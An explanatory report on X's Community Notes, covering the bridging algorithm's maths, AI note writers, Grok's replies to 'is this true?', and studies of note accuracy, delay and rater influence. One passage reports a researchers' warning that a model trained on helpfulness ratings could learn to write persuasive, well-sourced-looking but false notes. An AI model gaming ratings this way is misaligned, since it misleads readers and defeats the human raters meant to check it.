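# Should AI-generated context on social media posts meet the cross-partisan standard of crowd-sourced notes?

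## Crowd-written notes and AI explanations on social media

Volunteers for Community Notes, a system on the social media platform X, write short, sourced notes on posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree in their ratings both find it helpful. This requirement is the cross-partisan test, and the scoring method behind it is a bridging algorithm. Since 2025, AI systems have also been adding context to posts on X. Some draft notes and submit them to the volunteers, while X's assistant Grok answers users' questions directly in the thread without anyone's approval. This raises the question of whether all AI-generated context should have to pass the same test, and what passing it would prove.

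### One post and three routes

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that spread during the ballot count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. A right-wing influencer took a screenshot of the Associated Press website while the agency was updating its totals, and the changing numbers circulated as evidence that someone was rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk, who owns X, helped spread the allegation, which California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed. Renée DiResta has studied election rumours for several election cycles and now runs an AI note writer.

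A volunteer who wanted to correct the screenshot would write a note. According to X's developer documentation, a note consists of up to 280 characters, including a link to a source, plus a classification of the post as misleading or not and a reason such as "factual error" or "missing important context". The volunteer might write that the Associated Press was still updating its totals, and link to the agency's response. Other volunteers then rate the draft helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The company has no vote, and according to its help page, notes do not represent its viewpoint and its teams cannot edit them. If the draft passes, everyone who opens the post sees the note beneath it, under the line "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". In *The Making of Community Notes*, the system's designers, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, recall rewriting that line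 many times to make clear that the box came from other users and not from the company.

A note usually takes most of a day to be published. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 69,157 posts from the spring of 2025 in *Asking Grok*. Where a post received a note, the first draft came a median of 10 hours after the post, and the first published note came after a median of 21 hours. These figures predate AI note writing and cover only posts that someone had also asked Grok about.

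A reader who wants a faster answer can tag @grok in a reply to the post and ask "is this true?" Grok, developed by Musk's company xAI, runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. It can also draw on current discussion on X. Grok leaves many requests unanswered, and the answers it does give can be fluent but wrong. In the threads that *Fact-check?* (2026) examines, users almost always ask only "is this true?", so the model has to infer from the post which claim they mean. This matters a good deal for the Los Angeles screenshot, because the numbers did change but people drew a false conclusion from the change.

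Grok's replies appear in the thread without anyone approving them, a median of 2.68 minutes after the request. The median request for verification came six hours after the post, however, so even a fast reply often arrives late. Bobek and colleagues found that a typical reply gets only 44 views, which suggests that its main reader is the person who asked.

An AI-written note starts from some of the same signals as a volunteer's note. X treats formal requests for a note, and replies such as "@grok is this true?", as signs that a post may need context, and it places such posts in feeds that AI note writers can read. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the AI system then researches the claim, drafts a note and submits it. Academics and independent developers run some of these systems, and X's own Community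 Notes team runs the largest, the Community Writer. Each account must first pass automatic checks on 50 practice notes. Raters see a label in purple text identifying the note as AI-generated, but the same human raters and algorithm evaluate it as they would a volunteer's note, and if it passes, it appears in the same place under the post.

Drafting a note takes less time than the steps before and after it. In June 2026 the median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest feed, which only AI writers with a good record can use, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest. The draft then needs ratings, generally at least ten, before it can appear. DiResta says state and local government websites often block automated retrieval, so her bot also has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

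Volunteers and AI systems both submitted notes on the Los Angeles allegation. None cleared the rating process, so people who saw the claim on X were shown no published note correcting it.

### What a note's status means

Every note on X has one of three statuses at any given moment.

- **Currently Rated Helpful:** raters who normally disagree have agreed that the note is helpful. X shows it to everyone. This is what "published note" means.
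- **Currently Rated Not Helpful:** raters have reached the opposite consensus, and the public does not see the note. About five ratings can be enough.
- **Needs More Ratings:** there is no consensus either way. The public does not see these notes either.

The algorithm infers who "normally disagrees" from people's rating histories, without asking their party. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page introducing the version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, gives an example in which Alex and Harshita rate five notes on football videos helpful, while Maria rates all five not helpful. If all three then rate a new note about the football championship helpful, Maria's rating is the most informative because she usually dislikes such notes. The formula for the helpfulness score is more complicated but follows the same idea.

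Needs More Ratings is the easiest status to misread because it covers both notes that hardly anyone has looked at and notes that many people have rated but disagreed about. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes with this status in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, too few in practice for publication. An unpublished note is therefore weak evidence that the two sides disagree about it, and even weaker evidence that it is wrong. Most notes stay unpublished. The dashboard described in Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* shows 10.9% of proposed notes as visible on X.

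The word "currently" also means that a note's status can change. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. Raters had made it "helpful" about three hours after someone proposed it. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down, and after about a day the note's status had returned to Needs More Ratings.

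### From Birdwatch to AI note writers

Twitter, now X, began the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, with 500 participants on the first day. Readers had to visit a separate website to see notes, and a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". The team had no bridging algorithm yet because it had no ratings to test one on. Baxter and colleagues developed the algorithm during the pilot, before notes reached all US users in October 2022 and the rest of the world that December.

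Grok began replying publicly on X on 7 March 2025. The heise article *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* describes a test that day, which found that users could question Grok by tagging it, although it did not respond to a follow-up.

On 1 July 2025, X announced that outside developers could build AI systems to write notes, as Bloomberg Law's *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking* (2025) reported that day. MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X* reported that the company expected the first AI-written notes by the end of that month, but Miller and colleagues date the admission of the first AI writer to 2 September 2025. By June 2026, the Community Writer alone accounted for 52% of published notes.

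Collaborative notes followed on 5 February 2026. When a volunteer requests a note, Grok drafts one, and other volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes. The system then reviews their input and replaces the text if it finds the new version meaningfully better. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reported that at first only "top writers", volunteers with a strong record of published notes, could request one. Volunteers who rate a note can now also help revise it, whereas rating and writing had been fairly separate before.

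Musk said in July 2026 that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note, according to Campbell (2026), in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*. Notes have a median delay of 21 hours, so many readers may have already seen a post by the time its note arrives, and a message could still reach them.

### Versions on other platforms

Meta runs the most developed system of crowd-written notes outside X. Contributors to Facebook, Instagram and Threads can write notes of up to 500 characters with a link to a source, and a note appears only when people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. According to Meta's policy page, *Community Notes*, as of September 2026 the feature has fully launched only in the United States, where Meta has ended its programme of paying outside organisations to check facts. Meta has begun testing in 16 Latin American countries,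 where people can sign up as contributors, but it is not yet publishing their notes and the fact-checking programme continues. Meta notifies some people who shared or commented on a post before its note appeared, but a note does not reduce how widely the post can spread.

In 2024, YouTube announced a test of notes on videos. TikTok calls its version Footnotes. In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) described YouTube as still testing its feature and TikTok as still rolling its version out. In September 2026, Miller and colleagues listed both among the platforms that have adopted the approach. AI replies and cross-partisan notes appear together most visibly on X, and most of the available evidence comes from there.

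### What "meeting the standard" can mean

Someone who wants AI-generated context to meet the standard of Community Notes could be asking for quite different things.

The strictest demand is that human raters approve each text before the public sees it. AI-written notes already work this way. Extending the rule to Grok's replies would remove the main reason people ask Grok, which is to get an answer within minutes. It would also be an odd use of volunteers' time, since a reply that 44 people see would need about ten ratings before it could appear.

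A looser approach is to display the AI reply immediately and have raters judge it, or a sample of the assistant's replies, later. A platform could then withdraw or label the replies that fail, or publish a score for the assistant as a whole. Readers would still get quick answers, but early readers would also see the bad ones, and no one could tell from a good overall score whether a particular reply was sound.

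A developer can also train a model to write text that raters are likely to approve, which Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback. In their proposal, one model learns to predict how different kinds of raters would rate a text. The system combines those predictions into an expected helpfulness score and rewards the writing model for text that scores well. Readers may therefore see text that no person has rated, and the predicted ratings may be inaccurate for a breaking story unlike anything in the training data.

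These demands are compatible. X's team has trained one of the models inside the Community Writer on what people previously found helpful, and human raters still evaluate its notes. Li and colleagues also favour both community training and human rating. They hold that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. If they are right, people would not place the same trust in an excellently trained model whose notes had no human raters.

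### Truth, trust and acceptance across disagreement

A note is true if its statements match the facts, which takes evidence to establish. Readers trust a note if they are prepared to rely on it, which depends partly on them and on where they think it came from. A note has cross-partisan acceptance if people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Community Notes measures only acceptance, and its designers are careful about the distinction. Emily Thai, who worked on the project as a consultant, said in *The Making of Community Notes* that nobody on the team uses the phrase "fact check". People who tag Grok to ask "is this true?" are usually asking about truth, so a comparison that scores both products on one scale needs to specify whether it measures truth, trust or cross-partisan acceptance.

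Well-supported corrections existed for claims about the Los Angeles count, but none was accepted and shown. The pattern may be common in elections. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 US midterms, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure does not show whether raters rejected a note, too few people rated it, or nobody wrote one.

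Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, defends this silence. He doubts there is a point in showing a correct note if it will not inform the people who see it, and argues that a note many readers see as biased could reduce trust in all the others. The argument is persuasive when applied to readers who have already taken a side, but less so for someone with no view on the Los Angeles count, who could have learned something from a note that committed partisans would have rejected.

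A user can also trust context that raters haven't accepted, such as a reply from Grok that no rater has seen. DiResta, who has supported the notes since 2022, thinks people who distrust institutions can take a crowd's correction seriously even though they would dismiss the same facts from a professional fact-checker.

Acceptance is some evidence that a note is true. Jay Baxter, who led the early work on the algorithm, argues that people who have often disagreed tend to agree on a note only when it is accurate. Raters have stopped some bad AI drafts, including one found by Columbia Journalism Review that placed a September 2025 incident after the end of Donald Trump's presidency. But the algorithm's designers calibrated it on notes that people wrote. Li and colleagues warn that a model optimised for helpfulness ratings might learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are false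 but appear well sourced, and that raters would find these harder to catch than a mistake about who is president.

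## How the bridging algorithm decides which notes appear

Under Birdwatch's original 84% rule, a large group of like-minded users could get a note published without persuading anyone else. In March 2022 Twitter replaced the rule with the bridging algorithm. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) found in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that the estimated polarization of contributors and their notes fell after the change.

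### Predicting every rating

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes how the bridging algorithm works. It uses matrix factorization, a technique online shops use to predict which products a customer will like from the tastes of similar customers. The algorithm makes the same kind of prediction, but uses it to find notes whose appeal does not depend on taste.

X codes a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. For a rater u and a note n, the algorithm predicts the rating as

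r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- **μ** is the general baseline, which is high if people tend to rate notes helpful.
- **iᵤ** is the rater's leniency. Some people approve of nearly everything and others of very little.
- **iₙ** is the note's helpfulness score, which the technical papers call the note intercept. Publication depends mainly on this number.
- **fᵤ** is the rater factor, a position on a viewpoint scale that has zero in the middle.
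- **fₙ** is the note factor, which shows which end of the scale the note appeals to.

The product fᵤ · fₙ raises the predicted rating when the rater's and note's factors have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. When the note's factor is near zero, the rater's viewpoint hardly affects the prediction.

Nobody enters these values by hand. The algorithm adjusts all of them together, in small steps, to make the following total (the "loss") as low as possible:

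Σ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15 (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part adds up the squared gaps between the actual and predicted ratings. The other two parts are penalties on the values for every rater and note, and they grow as those values move away from zero. They limit how much a handful of ratings can affect the results. The weights of 0.15 and 0.03 come from the 2022 version, and they penalize a high helpfulness score five times as heavily as an equally large factor. Wojcik and colleagues chose these weights because they worried more about publishing a poor note than about missing a good one.

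If people's viewpoints can explain why they liked a note, the algorithm attributes their support to viewpoint, and only the remaining support counts towards the helpfulness score. The formula has no term for the note's wording, its sources or whether a person or an AI wrote it, and the algorithm never checks facts.

### An example with two notes

This simplified example leaves out the penalties, the baseline and the raters' leniency, and treats the raters' positions as known. Eight raters are at −1 on the viewpoint scale and two are at +1. All eight raters at −1 rate Note A helpful, and both raters at +1 rate it not helpful. In each group, half the raters rate Note B helpful and half rate it somewhat helpful.

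| | Average from the eight at −1 | Average from the two at +1 | Average of all ten | Score at viewpoint zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Note A wins under majority voting. The bridging algorithm in effect fits a line to each note's ratings across the viewpoint scale and scores the note by the line's height at the midpoint, viewpoint zero. For Note A, the line falls from 1 to 0 and its height at the midpoint is 0.50. The line's slope, −0.5, is the note factor. For Note B, the line is flat at 0.75, so the note factor is zero and all of the support counts toward the score.

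The algorithm fits a slope because doing so improves its predictions. If the algorithm had to predict the same rating of Note A from everyone, the best prediction would be 0.80, with squared errors totaling 1.60. A line with a slope of −0.5 predicts all ten ratings exactly.

Suppose eight more people at −1 rate Note A helpful. Its average rises to 0.89, enough to pass under the old 84% rule, but its score at viewpoint zero stays at 0.50. If instead one of the two raters at +1 changes from "not helpful" to "helpful", the score rises to 0.75, which no number of extra helpful ratings at −1 could achieve.

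### From a score to a status

The 2022 version of the algorithm scored only notes with at least five ratings and counted only raters who had rated at least ten notes. It published notes with a helpfulness score of 0.40 or higher and labeled those at −0.08 or lower "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Notes in between needed more ratings. The scores in the example above are on a different scale, because real helpfulness scores exclude the baseline μ.

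The algorithm ran twice. After the first run, it compared each person's early ratings with the provisional results. It counted only ratings that were among a note's first five and came within 48 hours, so that nobody could score well by copying a result. Before the second run, it dropped anyone who had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time or whose own notes had done badly. The filter removed roughly half of the raters and ratings. It keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it can also exclude someone who was right when most others were wrong.

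X publishes the code and its documentation, so outsiders can follow later changes. Community Notes' *contributor scores*, a page of that documentation, still requires ten ratings before a new rater's ratings may count. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, list what X has added to the basic formula, including:

- separate models for particular topics and groups of raters;
- a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings;
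- a limit on the note factor, which must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

The last of these blocks a note that leans too far to one side, however high its helpfulness score.

The basic formula still accounts for most of X's decisions about which notes appear. Andreou and Sirivianos re-estimated it from the public ratings and compared the results with those decisions. A randomly chosen published note has a higher re-estimated score than a randomly chosen rejected note 99.3% of the time. The figure falls to 88.0% when the comparison group also includes notes that still need ratings, for which the extra rules and minimums matter more.

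Other platforms may not work this way. Meta began with X's algorithm but now combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus", according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). Neither Meta nor TikTok had released its algorithm or ratings, according to a public comment on the website of the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions.

### Why late notes start behind

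As a side effect, the penalties pull a note's helpfulness score toward zero, most strongly when the note has few ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) shows that if the viewpoint values are held fixed, the score is a fraction. The numerator is the sum of what remains of each rating after subtracting the baseline, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint. The denominator is the number of ratings plus a penalty weight. The weight is constant, so its effect shrinks as more ratings arrive.

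The table below uses an invented penalty weight of 5. The numbers show the shape of the effect but not its strength on X, which depends on how the code scales the penalty.

| Number of ratings | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the remainders average 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Score if the remainders average 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Raters' opinion of each note is the same in every column. With a threshold of 0.40, the better-liked note passes after ten ratings, while the other needs 40.

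This puts late notes at a disadvantage. During the pilot, most ratings came from people who came across a post during normal Twitter use. A note added after most people have seen the post will collect ratings slowly, and it may stay below the threshold when an identical note written six hours earlier would have passed. Faster drafting can therefore make an AI-written note appear sooner and make it more likely to get enough ratings to pass.

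New raters also start near zero on the viewpoint scale, so the algorithm treats them as neutral until it has enough of their ratings to estimate their viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues see this as a weakness because neutral raters have the most influence on a note's helpfulness score. A committed partisan with a short record can therefore look like the impartial judge that the system is designed to reward.

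### What the viewpoint scale measures

The scale comes from past ratings alone, so it has no built-in left or right. The choice of positive end is arbitrary because reversing every sign would leave the predictions unchanged.

In the United States, the scale closely matches left and right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, re-estimated the scale from 133 million ratings and compared it with X users' political positions, inferred from which members of parliament or Congress they follow. For members of Congress, 95.0% of notes on Republicans' posts fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other.

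They also found that the scale picked up the main division in political networks on X in each of 12 other countries, including Japan, Brazil, France and Poland. This is encouraging because the algorithm's developers had designed and tested it only on American data. It also means that "people who usually disagree" can be divided over something different in each country, so a note that passes in one has not been shown to bridge the divisions in another.

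If the algorithm's scale reflects the main political division, the algorithm will also hold back notes on the issues that divide the two sides. During the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of election-related notes were published, compared with 14.7% of all notes. Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that the system might struggle with contentious politics and, in an extreme case, work well only on trivial topics.

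A different problem, according to Andreou and Sirivianos, is that a single scale can overlook real agreement. Two people may vote for the same party while only one trusts public health agencies. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, they have agreed despite that difference, but the algorithm treats them as having the same viewpoint. When Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, adding a second scale improved its predictions of unseen ratings, while a third added little. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions.

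The second division seems to matter for publication. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly split raters politically, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. They acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful, because the model gives them low helpfulness scores whether it uses one scale or two. The gap therefore does not show how many good notes X fails to publish.

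Wojcik and colleagues kept to one scale because adding a second reduced the prediction error in the pilot data only from 0.076 to 0.073, and they feared that the model would start fitting noise. Goyal and colleagues share this concern, since a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of all notes. But the pilot model learned from about 124,000 ratings, and the public data now contain more than a thousand times as many. The designers said from the start that they expected to add scales as the contributor base grew, and the case for doing so now looks fairly strong.

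### The original tests

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. A control group saw potentially misleading tweets without notes, a treatment group saw the tweets with notes, and both groups said whether they agreed with each tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweets with notes and said whether each note was helpful.

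The December 2021 survey had 7,387 respondents and used 38 notes. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% less likely for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The bridging algorithm's choices also scored higher on helpfulness than notes chosen by simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

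These figures probably overstate the algorithm's performance, because the team had used the same survey to choose it from eight candidate methods, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly luck. A second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 notes, gives a fairer estimate. In that survey, a note reduced agreement with the tweet by about 26%, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

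The parties differed much more in whether they found the notes helpful. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. A note can therefore pass a test of agreement among volunteers and still seem helpful to noticeably more of one party's supporters than the other's in the general public. Many Republicans who did not call a note helpful may still have learned something from it, since the notes changed agreement by a similar amount in both parties.

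The surveys also asked whether the tweet was accurate, and the notes made no significant difference to the answers. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept that a particular claim is wrong but still call the tweet "accurate" because they feel it expresses a larger truth.

Twitter then ran an experiment on the live platform, showing notes to some randomly chosen users and hiding them from others. Those who could see the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. The true effect may be larger, because delays in the data made it hard to tell who had seen a note.

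These tests all measured how notes affect readers, without checking whether the notes were true. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the system guarantees that notes are true.

### The influence of very active raters

A small share of raters casts most of the ratings, although the formula assumes a broad crowd. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) examined about 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that 20% of raters had cast about 80% of them.

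The most active raters are the most partisan. Nudo and colleagues inferred each rater's leaning from how they rated notes on posts by Republican and Democratic accounts. The most active tenth split into two clearly separated camps and leaned Republican overall, while less active raters showed a more mixed pattern.

To see how much these people matter, Nudo and colleagues reran X's public code without them. Removing the ten most active raters caused 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) to lose that status. Another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" rating. When they removed 10,000 raters, less than 1% of the total, the overlap between the old and new sets of "not helpful" notes fell to 69%.

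Ten people can affect thousands of notes without necessarily being able to push through whatever they like. Notes near the threshold need every rating they have, so deleting any large batch of ratings would remove some of them from view. Ratings from strong partisans are also useful, because a bridging algorithm learns most when someone approves of a note from the other side. It is more worrying that a note's appearance may depend on whether one of a few very active people happened to see it. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person's activity can count, or giving the most active raters less weight.

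Coordinated or biased raters can also distort the results, as the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) show.

### Giving careful raters more weight

Once the standard algorithm has accounted for leniency and viewpoint, it gives every remaining rater an equal say. Goyal and colleagues propose to change this by adding one number per person, which they call quality sensitivity and write as ρ:

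r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ · iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Every rater starts with a ρ of 1, which gives the standard formula. A rater's ρ rises if their ratings, adjusted for leniency and viewpoint, closely follow notes' final helpfulness scores. It falls if they rate at random, approve of everything or simply support their own side. Goyal and colleagues show that trusting the raters whose behaviour is easiest to predict would instead favour pure partisans, who are among the most predictable.

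Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most raters kept close to the standard weight, with the median almost exactly at it, but the lowest 1% had about half of it or less. Sensitivity also appears to be a real trait. When the researchers split very active raters' ratings into two random halves and estimated sensitivity separately in each, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was only 0.41 for the whole population, so the estimates are much less reliable for occasional raters.

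The main benefit would be speed. Among notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy as the standard one. A note that now needs 20 ratings for a reliable score would need about 15. Goyal and colleagues also simulated groups of partisans who voted down good notes from the other side. These attacks still moved the notes' scores, but 8–39% less than under the standard algorithm.

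Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy in the speed test by comparing each method's early scores with its own later scores, so a method that quickly settled on the wrong answer would also have done well. They partly address this by testing the methods on artificial data in which they knew each note's true quality. The new method estimated that quality better than the standard one, but they generated the data from assumptions much like the method's own. On real notes, ρ measures how well a person anticipates other raters' verdict, so someone who correctly rejects a popular falsehood would lose influence. A patient group could also build up its weight by rating uncontroversial notes carefully for months, then use it on the few notes it cares about.

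## What the algorithm lets through, delays and leaves out

The cross-partisan test can fail by publishing a wrong note or by withholding a right one. A stricter test usually publishes fewer wrong notes but withholds more right ones. The algorithm's designers deliberately favoured strictness, so we would expect published notes to be accurate and many good notes to be missing.

Researchers can measure how often the algorithm publishes wrong notes fairly easily, by comparing published notes with the evidence. It is harder to measure how often it blocks correct ones. Around nine in ten notes never appear, but these include duplicates, opinions and mistakes, which the algorithm is supposed to stop. To count the correct notes among them, researchers have to judge the unpublished notes or start from posts already known to be false.

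### How accurate published notes are

The clearest figure comes from a 2024 research letter in the medical journal JAMA. Allen and colleagues, a team led from the University of California San Diego, checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. The notes came from the year after December 2022, and the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The team found 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and one note (0.5%) inaccurate. Nearly half cited highly credible sources, 44% moderately credible ones and 7% sources of low credibility, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024).

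One note in 205 was inaccurate, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which is still low. But the finding covers only notes about COVID-19 vaccines. These mostly dealt with side effects and conspiracy theories, according to Scimex's *Community notes can help counter COVID-19 vax misinformation on X (formerly Twitter)*. Volunteers can usually find published research to cite on those subjects, but they have much less evidence when writing about a ballot count an hour after a rumour starts. The sample also predates AI note writers and contains only published notes, so it can't be used to estimate how many accurate notes the algorithm held back.

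Some of this accuracy comes from professional fact-checkers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that note writers frequently rely on their work, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that citing a source makes a note 2.33 times as likely to reach "helpful" status. If platforms stop paying for professional fact-checks, as Meta has in the United States, volunteers and AI writers may both have less to cite.

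There is less evidence from contested politics. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the 2026 midterms and sorted them by subject with an AI model. A manual check of 5% of the notes agreed with the model 90% of the time. About a quarter of the notes concerned US politics, and some of these refuted claims by politicians, whose posts Meta used to exempt from fact-checking. However, many notes offered unnecessary context or opinions instead of checking facts. An accuracy score would miss this fault, because a note can be accurate and satisfy both sides without informing readers.

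Wrong notes can also reach the public without passing the test. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that led people to accuse the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulating a protest video. The footage was genuine, but users spread a screenshot of the note before raters had finished evaluating it.

### What a published note does to a post

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 on which someone had proposed a note. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these posts, the researchers built a "synthetic control", an average of posts whose notes never appeared, weighted so that it gained views, likes, replies and reposts at the same pace as the real post until the real post's note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the gap between the real post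 and its synthetic control afterwards.

In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes than it otherwise would have. Replies fell by 21.9% and views by only 13.5%, so people still saw the post but were much less willing to pass it on.

Over the post's whole life, the fall in reposts was only 11.6%. Together, the two figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened by the time the notes appeared. The results by speed show how much this matters:

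| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in reposts over the post's life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The slowest notes may even have drawn attention to old posts, which gained 13.6% more views and 27.0% more replies than expected. Slaughter and colleagues caution that posts with fast notes may differ in other ways from posts with slow ones, so speed may not explain the whole pattern.

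*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) used a different design, difference-in-differences. It paired each post that received a note with a similar post that did not, then compared how reposting changed in each pair after the note appeared. The final version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, draws on 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and found that a note reduced later reposts by 61.2%. Notes also made the users who wrote the posts 94.3% more likely to delete them, according to the University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*.

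The estimates of 46.1% and 61.2% conflict less than they seem to. Slaughter and colleagues compared their result with monthly estimates from Chuai's team for the same part of 2023, which ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%. In the 2024 version of the study, the effect grew over time, from about 25% in the first two months to 70.5% after 21 months. Neither team could randomly assign notes to posts, but Twitter's own experiment randomly chose who saw the notes and also found a clear fall in sharing.

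Chuai and colleagues also found that delay limits the benefit. The median published note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts with notes had received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. According to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026), notes reduced total engagement by an estimated 14.9% and had less effect on political posts and posts from prominent accounts. Delay may also explain why an earlier paper, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), found no reduction in engagement attributable to the system's expansion when it compared misleading tweets from before and after.

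### False posts without a note

These benefits depend on a note appearing, which seems to be rare in an election. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no published note on 93.1% of the posts it examined. Those posts spread 27 false midterm claims, and for 23 of the claims NewsGuard found no note on any post. Elon Musk's account had promoted at least four false claims, all without notes.

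The Straits Times reported that 13 posts carried notes, which implies a sample of about 188. EconoTimes points out that the report, from the news agency AFP, did not give the sample size, the dates or the method of calculation. It is therefore unclear how NewsGuard chose the posts or how long it allowed for a note to appear.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest here. It sells news reliability ratings and a catalogue of false claims, as the product list on its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* shows, so it gains if customers conclude that volunteers cannot do the job. That is a reason to want NewsGuard to publish its selection method, though it does not make the count wrong, since anyone can see whether a post carries a note.

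The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, came closer to measuring how often the system withholds accurate notes. It examined 283 misleading posts about US elections and found that accurate notes were not shown on 209 of them (74%), according to Fortune (2024). The posts included 73 claiming that Democrats were importing illegal voters, which had 1.1 billion views. The two groups chose their posts differently, so the gap between 74% and 93.1% does not show that the system got worse between the two elections.

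Simulations avoid the problem of choosing posts because researchers decide in advance which notes are helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes under assumptions the researchers considered realistic. This share depends heavily on those assumptions and reached 80% when the simulated raters were more polarized.

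A rough calculation shows the combined effect of coverage and delay. If 7% of false election posts receive a note, and each note reduces its post's total reposts by 12%, then total reposts of false election posts fall by less than 1%. The real figure could be higher, because posts with notes tend to be more popular. Even so, a note that works well on its own post can do very little to limit the spread of a rumour across many posts.

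The share of notes that X publishes had also been falling before AI writers arrived, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. The decline may reduce the supply of future notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* compared new writers whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. The two groups' notes were probably about equally good, but writers whose note was published were 5% more likely to write another.

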